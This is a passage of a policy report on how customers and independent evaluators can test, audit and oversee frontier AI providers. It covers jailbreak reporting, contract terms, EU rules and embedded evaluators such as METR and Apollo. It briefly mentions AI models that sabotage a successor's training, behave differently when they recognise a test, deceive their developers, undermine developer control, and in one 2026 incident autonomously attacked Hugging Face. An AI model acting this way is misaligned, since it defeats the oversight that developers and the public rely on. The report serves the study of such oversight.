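Government funding has its own risks. The Record's *CISA pledges to continue backing CVE Program after April funding fiasco* describes how a dispute over the program's contract alarmed the security industry in April 2025. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, issued on CISA's behalf, attributes the dispute to contract administration, not funding, and says CISA resolved it before the contract lapsed. Even by that account, a service that defenders around the world rely on depended on a single contract that came close to lapsing. A jailbreak clearing house would be safer with several funders, none of whom could close it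 alone.

The strongest argument for starting small is that CERT/CC already has the staff, the contacts and experience dealing with reluctant vendors. A few providers could agree to accept jailbreak reports from CERT/CC, use one severity scale and let finders send CERT/CC the same reports they send the companies. This would cost far less than a new institution and would show whether there are enough serious jailbreaks affecting several companies to justify one.

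### The figures nobody publishes

The CVE list of software vulnerabilities is public, so anyone can count its entries, but people outside the AI companies can't make a similar count of jailbreaks. In April 2026 the list had about 327,000 entries, and Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, calculated that people were adding an average of 174 a day.

No provider publishes, for each of its models, how many jailbreak reports it receives, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long it takes to fix them. The share of reports that providers reject and the number they pass to competitors are also unknown. A bank choosing between two models therefore can't find out which company fixes serious jailbreaks faster, and a legislator can't tell whether voluntary reporting is working.

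Some of these figures would mislead if companies published them alone. Anthropic, which invites jailbreak reports in several ways, would probably report more of them than Google, which barely invites them, even if Anthropic's models were safer. Severity counts would depend on whose rubric the company used. Time to fix is more useful, but a company could count a jailbreak as fixed as soon as it deployed a filter that blocked only the exact prompt in the report. A fairer measure would run from the first report until an outside tester found that the jailbreak and close variations of it no longer worked.

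## What institutional customers can test and demand

Without such figures, a bank or hospital that wants to know how safe a model is must test it, inspect the provider or trust someone else's inspection. Institutional customers like these, which buy a model for their own work or build it into products, can do all three to some extent, but they can rarely make the provider change the model.

| Role | Who has it | Main terms | Can a finding change the model? |
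|---|---|---|---|
| Testing its own deployment | Any customer | The customer must not get past the provider's safeguards | Only if the provider decides to act |
| Early or restricted access | Organisations the provider selects | Vetting, security requirements, and access the provider can withdraw | Sometimes, but most findings concern the customer's own software |
| Audit rights by contract | Customers with data protection rights, and EU banks | Limits on frequency, cost and subject | Rarely, since audits mostly examine the company's controls |
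| Relying on a certificate | Customers who ask for the report | The report is usually confidential | No |
| A seat where the provider decides on release | Not offered in Project Glasswing or OpenAI's standard terms | None | It could delay or stop a release |

### Testing a deployment

Any customer can test how well a model does their own work, and providers expect them to. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes customers solely responsible for judging whether answers are accurate and suitable for their purposes.

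A hospital might put 300 questions from past cases to a model and have doctors check the answers. Even if none of the answers were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about one in a hundred, at the 95% confidence level. If staff then asked 2,000 questions a day, they could get about 20 dangerous answers daily. The hospital would also need to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model or its filters.

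The same agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and OpenAI includes this ban in its terms for US government customers. If a bank builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, its testers can try to make the chatbot reveal another client's balance, because this tests the bank's own controls. But if they get it to explain how to make a nerve agent, they have probably broken the agreement, even though the bank would want to know that its chatbot could do this.

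A bank that breaks the ban could lose its account and also face claims for indirect losses. The agreement normally protects both sides from such claims, but not a customer that breaks the restrictions on use. A cautious legal department might therefore forbid tests that a volunteer researcher would risk.

OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't mention benchmarking, so customers can apparently compare its models with others. Publishing the results is less straightforward, because neither OpenAI nor the customer may make public statements about their relationship without written permission. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid reverse engineering and using its services to build a competing product, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

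A customer that finds a flaw can rewrite its instructions to the model, filter the answers, limit which records the model can read, or switch to another model. Only the provider can repair the model itself, and OpenAI does not guarantee in the agreement that it will correct defects.

### Project Glasswing

Glasswing gives selected customers much more access. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

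The partners mainly use Mythos to test their own software. They look for holes in their code, attack their own systems as an intruder would, and examine finished programs without seeing the source code. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This work is very useful to the partners and to anyone who relies on their software, but a partner that found 500 holes in its payment system would still know little about whether someone could jailbreak Mythos.

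In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among them. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A regional hospital wouldn't meet that standard, though the company that makes its records software might.

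Since May, Anthropic has let Project Glasswing partners share their findings outside the programme, within the norms of responsible disclosure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* points out that critics' main complaint remains: a small group sees what Mythos can do before everyone else. Wider sharing helps a bank outside the programme fix a known vulnerability, but the bank still can't use Mythos to search its own code.

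Anthropic's Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, helped draft its jailbreak severity scale, as Anthropic acknowledged when Fable 5 returned. That is a bigger role than ordinary customers get, but these three companies also build AI models or sell access to them. The draft scale doesn't consider what a jailbroken model could do to patients, which a hospital might have asked Anthropic to include.

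On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes cyber safeguards for vetted customers. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
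| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems and writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None; reviewed with the US government |

By default, customers may use this access only for security work on their own code, products and infrastructure, including independent bug bounty research. The usage policy and other safeguards, such as those for biology, still apply. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The programme therefore gives customers a stronger tool for testing their own systems but no general permission to test Claude's safeguards.

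Customers who try a model early also get weaker legal protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. OpenAI's *Service Terms* offer early-access features "as-is" and exclude them from its promises to cover customers' legal claims. These terms are reasonable for an experiment, but a hospital shouldn't rely on a model offered under them to treat patients.

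### Hospitals, small banks and utilities

President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the government's software clearing house. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for smaller operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get cybersecurity tools. Where appropriate, these could include "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold.

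The order also provides early access to these models for trusted partners that developers and the government choose together. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that certain infrastructure operators would get 30 days of access before release. But the order's text offers the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, and sets no minimum period for those partners.

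Developers take part voluntarily, and the order gives a hospital no right it could enforce in court. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration has also kept the list of trusted partners private. A community bank can't tell from public documents whether similar banks have early access.

For most of these organisations, Defense Access is more practical. Anthropic says it suits most critical infrastructure operators, and an applicant doesn't need its own team of professional hackers. A hospital with no security staff could instead hire a firm that has Anthropic's approval to use Claude for clients. The firm's staff would run the model and give the hospital reviewed findings. Both options help a hospital protect its network, but neither shows whether the model the hospital uses for medical notes is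 safe.

### Amazon as customer, reseller and finder

Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that a customer's finding can change a model. But Amazon is an unusual customer. It uses Claude, sells it to other companies through its Bedrock cloud service, is a major investor in Anthropic and develops its own models.

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share the jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government restricted the model the next day, and Anthropic later trained a new filter against the technique.

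As an investor and reseller, Amazon stood to lose money if Fable 5 went offline, which makes it less likely that it exaggerated the danger for profit, but it also develops rival models and might have gained. Outsiders can't tell whether it exaggerated by guessing at its motives, which is another reason to have someone independent reproduce such findings.

Few customers could repeat what Amazon did. Amazon had researchers who were able to find the jailbreak. A community bank that found the same one could email Anthropic or use its cyber reporting programme, but it probably couldn't get senior officials on the phone that evening. Amazon's influence came from its size and connections, and being a customer would not have been enough.

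### Audits and notice under contract

OpenAI lets customers audit it only to the extent that data protection law requires. Under its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, a customer can audit OpenAI at most once a year and must pay for the audit. The audit must cause little disruption and be necessary to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as agreed. Where the law allows, OpenAI can provide a summary of its existing audit reports instead. The audit results are OpenAI's confidential information.

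A hospital could use this right to check whether OpenAI deletes patient data on time, but not to find out how many jailbreaks OpenAI had left unfixed, unless those jailbreaks put the hospital's personal data at risk. Even if the auditors found a serious flaw, the hospital couldn't publish it or freely warn another hospital.

The duty to notify customers has the same limit. OpenAI promises to tell a customer "without undue delay" about a breach involving its personal data. In the May 2025 services agreement, it also promises to notify customers of updates that materially reduce what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Neither promise would require OpenAI to tell customers about a universal jailbreak that exposes nobody's data and removes no feature.

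Anthropic says on its legal pages that it emails customers when it changes its main commercial terms. In an announcement after the Fable 5 suspension, it promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks. It made no similar promise to customers in that announcement, although it said it would tell users when the new filter blocked a request.

Telling thousands of customers about an unfixed jailbreak would probably tip off attackers, and most customers couldn't fix the model anyway. But once the provider has a defence, some customers need to know what happened. A bank whose agent can move money should check its logs for signs that anyone used the technique. A provider could send these customers the severity, the affected versions and the dates without describing the prompt.

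Contracts also leave customers with most of the cost when a model goes offline. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude liability for losses from a service suspension. Customers who relied on Fable 5 in June therefore had little prospect of compensation and needed a replacement ready.

### What EU banks can demand

Banks in the EU have more bargaining power. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms responsible for the risks of technology they buy, and it works largely through their contracts. Article 30, reprinted in Cloudflare's *EU- Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, requires written terms that clearly allocate each side's rights and obligations. According to *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, those terms must cover incidents, audits, termination and subcontractors,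 among other things.

The strongest rights apply to technology that supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's business or its compliance with the law. The contract for such technology must let the bank, its supervisor and an auditor the bank appoints inspect the supplier. Banks can share an audit with the supplier's other customers and make some use of certificates, but they shouldn't rely on them alone indefinitely.

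DORA covers AI providers when they supply technology services to banks. In August 2026 Goodwin analysed a statement by EU regulators about frontier AI and concluded that it placed no new legal duties on the providers. The regulators addressed the statement to banks and expect them to assess the frontier models in their technology. A bank can't force an AI company to accept an audit clause, but it may be unable to use the company's model for a critical function without one, which gives providers that want to sell to European banks a strong reason to agree.

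EU authorities can also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, EU authorities can therefore directly oversee Amazon but not Anthropic, which trained the model.

Audit rights can also exclude a supplier's subcontractors. In its *DORA Addendum*, the German translation company DeepL assumes that its service doesn't support critical functions and says that it can't give banks direct audit rights over its subcontractors. If the seller of an AI product built on another company's model had similar terms, a bank could inspect the seller but not the model's developer. Microsoft offers eligible financial customers a DORA addendum that lets them end their contract if they object to a material change involving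 an important subcontractor. That right may be of limited use if all the alternatives depend on the same model.

US supervisors have long taken a similar view of bought-in models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, that told banks to check outside vendors' models as well as their own. Banks were to ask for the vendor's test results, monitor how the model performed on their own business and plan for losing access to it. The guidance predates modern language models, but planning for lost access would have helped a bank that depended on Fable 5 in June.

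### What the EU AI Act gives firms that build on a model

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build AI systems on those models. The documentation must let these firms understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own legal duties. A software company that builds a medical assistant on Claude is entitled to it, but a hospital whose staff use a ready-made chatbot is not.

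The required documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, inputs and outputs, and the kinds of training data. It doesn't have to include the results of attacks on the safeguards. Providers of the most capable models must describe their adversarial testing, but in a separate file for regulators. The software company could therefore receive everything the law requires and still not know how easily someone could jailbreak its medical assistant.

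These firms can also complain to the EU's AI Office under Article 89 if they believe a provider has broken the Act. They have to give the facts, the provisions concerned and their reasons. A complaint could affect the model itself, since the AI Office has powers that a customer lacks. But not every flaw breaks the Act, and a firm that depends on a provider for its main product may hesitate to complain.

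### What certificates cover

Most customers will never inspect a provider, so they rely on reports by others. The most common is the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, areas such as privacy and availability. A Type II report assesses whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports through its compliance centre. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI gives customers its latest audit reports on request, once a year and in confidence.

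A SOC 2 report can give a bank good evidence that a provider removes former employees' access to client data, but it doesn't measure how often the provider's model gives dangerous answers.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, auditors check whether an organisation has a system for managing AI, which includes assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. For flaw reporting, they could check that someone reads the reports and that managers review what went wrong. But they don't set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and a company with a well-run process could still accept a risk that a hospital would not.

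The standard that comes closest to testing what the product does is AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025. It combines a review of a company's controls with technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to jailbreak it or make it leak data. Insurers have a reason to test properly because they pay for failures, but one that also wants its certificate widely adopted may be reluctant to make it too hard to get.

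An AIUC-1 certificate applies only to the version of an agent that the testers examined. If a bank connects that agent to its payment system, or the provider changes the underlying model, the test results may no longer apply. A customer should therefore ask which version the testers used, what they tried and how often it worked, since the customer can learn little of this from the certificate's name.

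### Release decisions

None of these rights lets a customer decide whether a provider releases a model. Anthropic gives Glasswing partners access, credits and a way to share what they learn, but doesn't mention giving them a vote on releases. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. Such testers can give the company reasons to delay a launch, but the company can still go ahead.

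OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows it to update its services without customers' consent. A customer can leave over a significant loss of function or stop using the model if harmful answers increase. A large cloud host has somewhat more power because it can decline to sell a model to its own customers, though the provider could still sell it directly.

A formal seat for customers might not improve safety much. Customers want safe models, but they also want new abilities quickly and fewer blocked requests. A software company that had complained about Fable 5's filters might have voted to weaken them. People harmed by a model, such as a hospital's patients or the targets of a cyberattack, often aren't customers.

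### A bank finds a leak

Suppose a German bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock to answer employees' questions about clients. A tester finds that a certain phrasing makes the model reveal details of a client whose records the employee asking isn't allowed to see.

The bank first needs to find the cause. If the bank gave the model access to too many records, it can fix the problem itself. If Bedrock mixed up data from different customers, Amazon has to fix it. The model may also have received both clients' records legitimately and ignored an instruction to keep them apart. Anthropic could make the model less likely to do this, but the bank should still stop giving the model records that the employee isn't allowed to see.

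While it investigates, the bank should block the route and tell both Amazon and Anthropic. It buys the service from Amazon, so its DORA contract should require Amazon to help with an incident involving that service. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for cloud marketplaces in its service terms. By default, it also has no access to customers' Bedrock prompts or the responses, so the bank would have to supply the evidence. The bank should first reproduce the leak with invented clients, because a report containing real client data could expose that data again.

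Anthropic may keep and review customers' inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models", even when customers use a cloud host. This would help Anthropic investigate the leak, but it also means another company holds confidential client data. Anthropic admitted that its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 had a real downside with customers.

Anthropic might not answer quickly. Its deadline for acknowledging reports covers security vulnerabilities but not harmful outputs, and a model that ignores an instruction and reveals a client's address could fall into either category. The bank would be wise to describe the leak as a security problem and ask its Amazon contact to pass the report on as well.

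If the tester used invented clients, nobody's data has leaked and the bank has found a flaw before it caused an incident. If employees have already seen real clients' details, the bank may have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, and the clients too if the risk to them is high. The bank must also send the financial supervisor a first report of a major technology incident within a day of learning of it.

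Other customers might not hear about the leak. If Amazon had exposed their data, it would have to tell them. But if their systems only had the same weakness, neither Amazon nor Anthropic would have a clear duty to warn them under the terms described above. The bank could warn other banks through a trusted information-sharing group, which DORA allows for cyber threats, or send the case to CERT/CC. Either step would be voluntary, and the bank would first have to check its confidentiality terms.

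### Why providers limit access, and what customers could do together

Providers have sound reasons to restrict some testing. A model that can find holes in a bank's software can also help someone break into that software. In June, Anthropic said no AI developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need the best cyber tools eventually. But each additional user given weaker safeguards adds an account an attacker could steal.

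Individual audits would also be hard to arrange. If 5,000 customers each sent auditors for two days a year, a provider would host about 27 audits on an average day. The auditors would mostly ask the same questions, and some might see other customers' data. Standard reports avoid these problems, but they let the provider decide much of what the auditors examine.

These reasons don't justify stopping a bank from testing whether its own chatbot will give weapons advice. A provider could allow such tests on a registered account, limit the topics they cover, and require testers to report their findings. Anthropic already checks customers' identities and security before it relaxes its cyber safeguards, so it has much of the process it would need.

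Customers could get more by making their demands together. European banks and insurers already audit cloud companies jointly through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which spares each member the cost of a separate audit. A similar group could send one team to an AI provider to check how it records, grades and fixes flaw reports, and share the results among its members. Hospitals that can't each afford an AI specialist could still join.

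The group could also ask for the same few clauses in every contract: permission to test safeguards on a registered account, notice of serious jailbreaks once they are fixed, and freedom to warn other customers. A provider would find it harder to dismiss a request from 50 banks than from one, though a provider with more demand than computing power might still refuse. Competing companies that negotiate together would need advice on competition law.

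Anthropic has suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. Its proposal concerns the security of software in general, so customers would have to press the body to cover flaws in AI models. Hospitals and small banks would also need seats on it, or the companies that sell the models would probably set the agenda.

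## Private evaluators and their independence

Private evaluators can get much more access to a model than most customers can. Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio test models for dangerous behaviour, sometimes inside the provider's offices, and publish what they find. A bank that relies on their reports needs to know what the provider let them see and how free they were to criticise the provider.

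### How an outside evaluation works

An evaluator and a provider first agree on a question. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, the question is how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation by its models.

They then agree on access and rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the agreement cover what the evaluator can see, how it must handle secrets, how it stays independent and what protects it from legal action. Nobody can foresee everything an evaluator will need, so the evaluator should also have a way to request more access. During its six-week pilot, Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

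An evaluator may run its own tests, check the provider's, or do both. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm companies' safety claims, add independent methods and supplement staff expertise. An evaluator that only confirms existing claims may miss risks the company didn't think to test for.

Before publication, the provider usually reads the draft and can ask the evaluator to remove confidential information. This protects real secrets, but it also gives the provider a chance to weaken an embarrassing report.

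### What each level of access can answer

| What the evaluator can use | A question it can answer | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How often does the released model give dangerous answers? | Whether the model or a separate filter refused a request |
| Models before release or without filters | What could the model do if someone got past its safeguards? | How the company uses the model internally |
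| The model's raw reasoning, and versions saved during training | When did a bad behaviour first appear? | Whether staff noticed it |
| Internal records | Did the company's monitors catch the behaviour, and what did staff do about it? | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff | What do the records mean, and what have the tests missed? | Anything staff don't know or won't discuss |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators in January 2026 had only the same kind of access as the public. This access is enough to prove that a jailbreak works, and it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

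But some risks can't be seen from outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the worst failures could happen inside the company long before release, for example if a model sabotaged the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

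Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, but its example is hard to dismiss.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 the non-profit METR began assessing whole companies as well as single models. In May it published a report on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises the finding that these agents were doing significant engineering work. METR also thought that checking a company periodically was much more promising than checking a single model at launch for detecting misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions.

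METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, addressed the more sensitive question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If models can eventually build more powerful models with little human help, they may improve faster than people can check them.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's work raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build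 its successors, and that some people called for regulation.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

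METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public, but it couldn't show readers enough to decide who was right. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same files might have reached a different conclusion, so it matters whether METR has any reason to favour Anthropic.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard for evaluators' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. People who work at each of these organisations also helped write the standard, according to the citation in *Key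 Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

Several of its requirements bear directly on independence:

- **Control (2.2):** the provider must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest (2.4):** the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts. This includes any stake that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.
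- **Flaws found along the way (5.4):** the evaluator must publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities, as Transluce has done.

Evaluators also fill in a checklist, so readers can compare the conditions behind different reports. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the questions are too narrow. The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company at the same time, so it leaves out someone who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer from it.

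METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment even though one of the evaluators in its Anthropic assessment was talking to Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source for this is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. The checklist for METR's May report, which covered OpenAI, didn't mention that a contributor had recently left OpenAI.

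Scientific journals ask for more disclosure. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily copy that rule, since evaluators would only have to disclose more. Excluding everyone with a recent tie would be harder, because many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that build them. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise from US heart associations, which let experts with a relevant tie discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. An evaluation team could similarly let a former employee run tests but leave the conclusions to others.

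AEF-1 also doesn't stop a provider's competitor from controlling an evaluator, which could let the competitor influence how the public sees the provider's model. The evaluator would, however, have to disclose the competitor's stake.

### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", partly so that others could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day.

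The AI Evaluator Forum replied on 18 September with an open letter, which also cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Transluce later put the number at over 200. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings.
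2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Any redaction should be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
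4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid private conversations with employees. Customers' sensitive data would be an exception.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations and could get more work if companies accept the letter. But the conditions would also stop them from selling other substantial services to a company they assess.

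### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made agreements since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them.

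OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. The table includes details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like access; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
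| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff; nothing public about internal-only models |
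| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to raise a concern privately.

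OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. It expects to deepen these relationships and says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily, but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

Some of the publication limits are more serious than the missing Slack messages. Evaluators embed partly because dangerous behaviour may appear in models that the company never releases. Transluce will work with at least one such model but can't publish its results on that model, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

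Goodfire's position is the hardest to reconcile with the letter. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, according to Bak-Coleman, so OpenAI's main rival may own part of a company that OpenAI calls an independent assessor. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it.

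OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They may reveal a lot about whether its models deceive their developers, but a bank probably couldn't use them to find out how quickly OpenAI fixes reported jailbreaks.

### Who chooses the evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own tests or on outsiders the companies select. A company that can pick its evaluator can avoid a harsh one, or decline to invite one back without explaining why. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the company therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

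Refusing payment still helps evaluators stay independent. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR runs on donations but also uses access and computing credits from AI companies. Donors can have interests too, and Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for not requiring evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

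Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably require it to withdraw.

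Working in the company's offices could strengthen those ties. Evaluators who have lunch with the safety team every day may find it harder to report the team's mistakes. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Scientific American* article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

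METR's November review is some evidence against this worry, since METR disputed Anthropic's position on its warning threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of whether the risk was low, and readers can't see enough of the evidence to judge whether METR was too generous. Gyges has a stronger point about authority. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. The bad publicity this would cause gives METR some protection, but perhaps not enough in a serious dispute. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

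*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with a company. But each new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and there are few evaluators to rotate. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Using several evaluators at once, as the September letter recommends, seems a better safeguard because they can check one another.

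*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that whoever controls the infrastructure of testing, including computing power, data, funding and access to the model, can limit an evaluation even if the evaluator is honest. A useful test from the paper is whether the evaluator can publish, repeat and continue the work. Transluce can publish much of its OpenAI assessment, but it would need OpenAI's permission to repeat the assessment in March.

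### Whether access produces evidence

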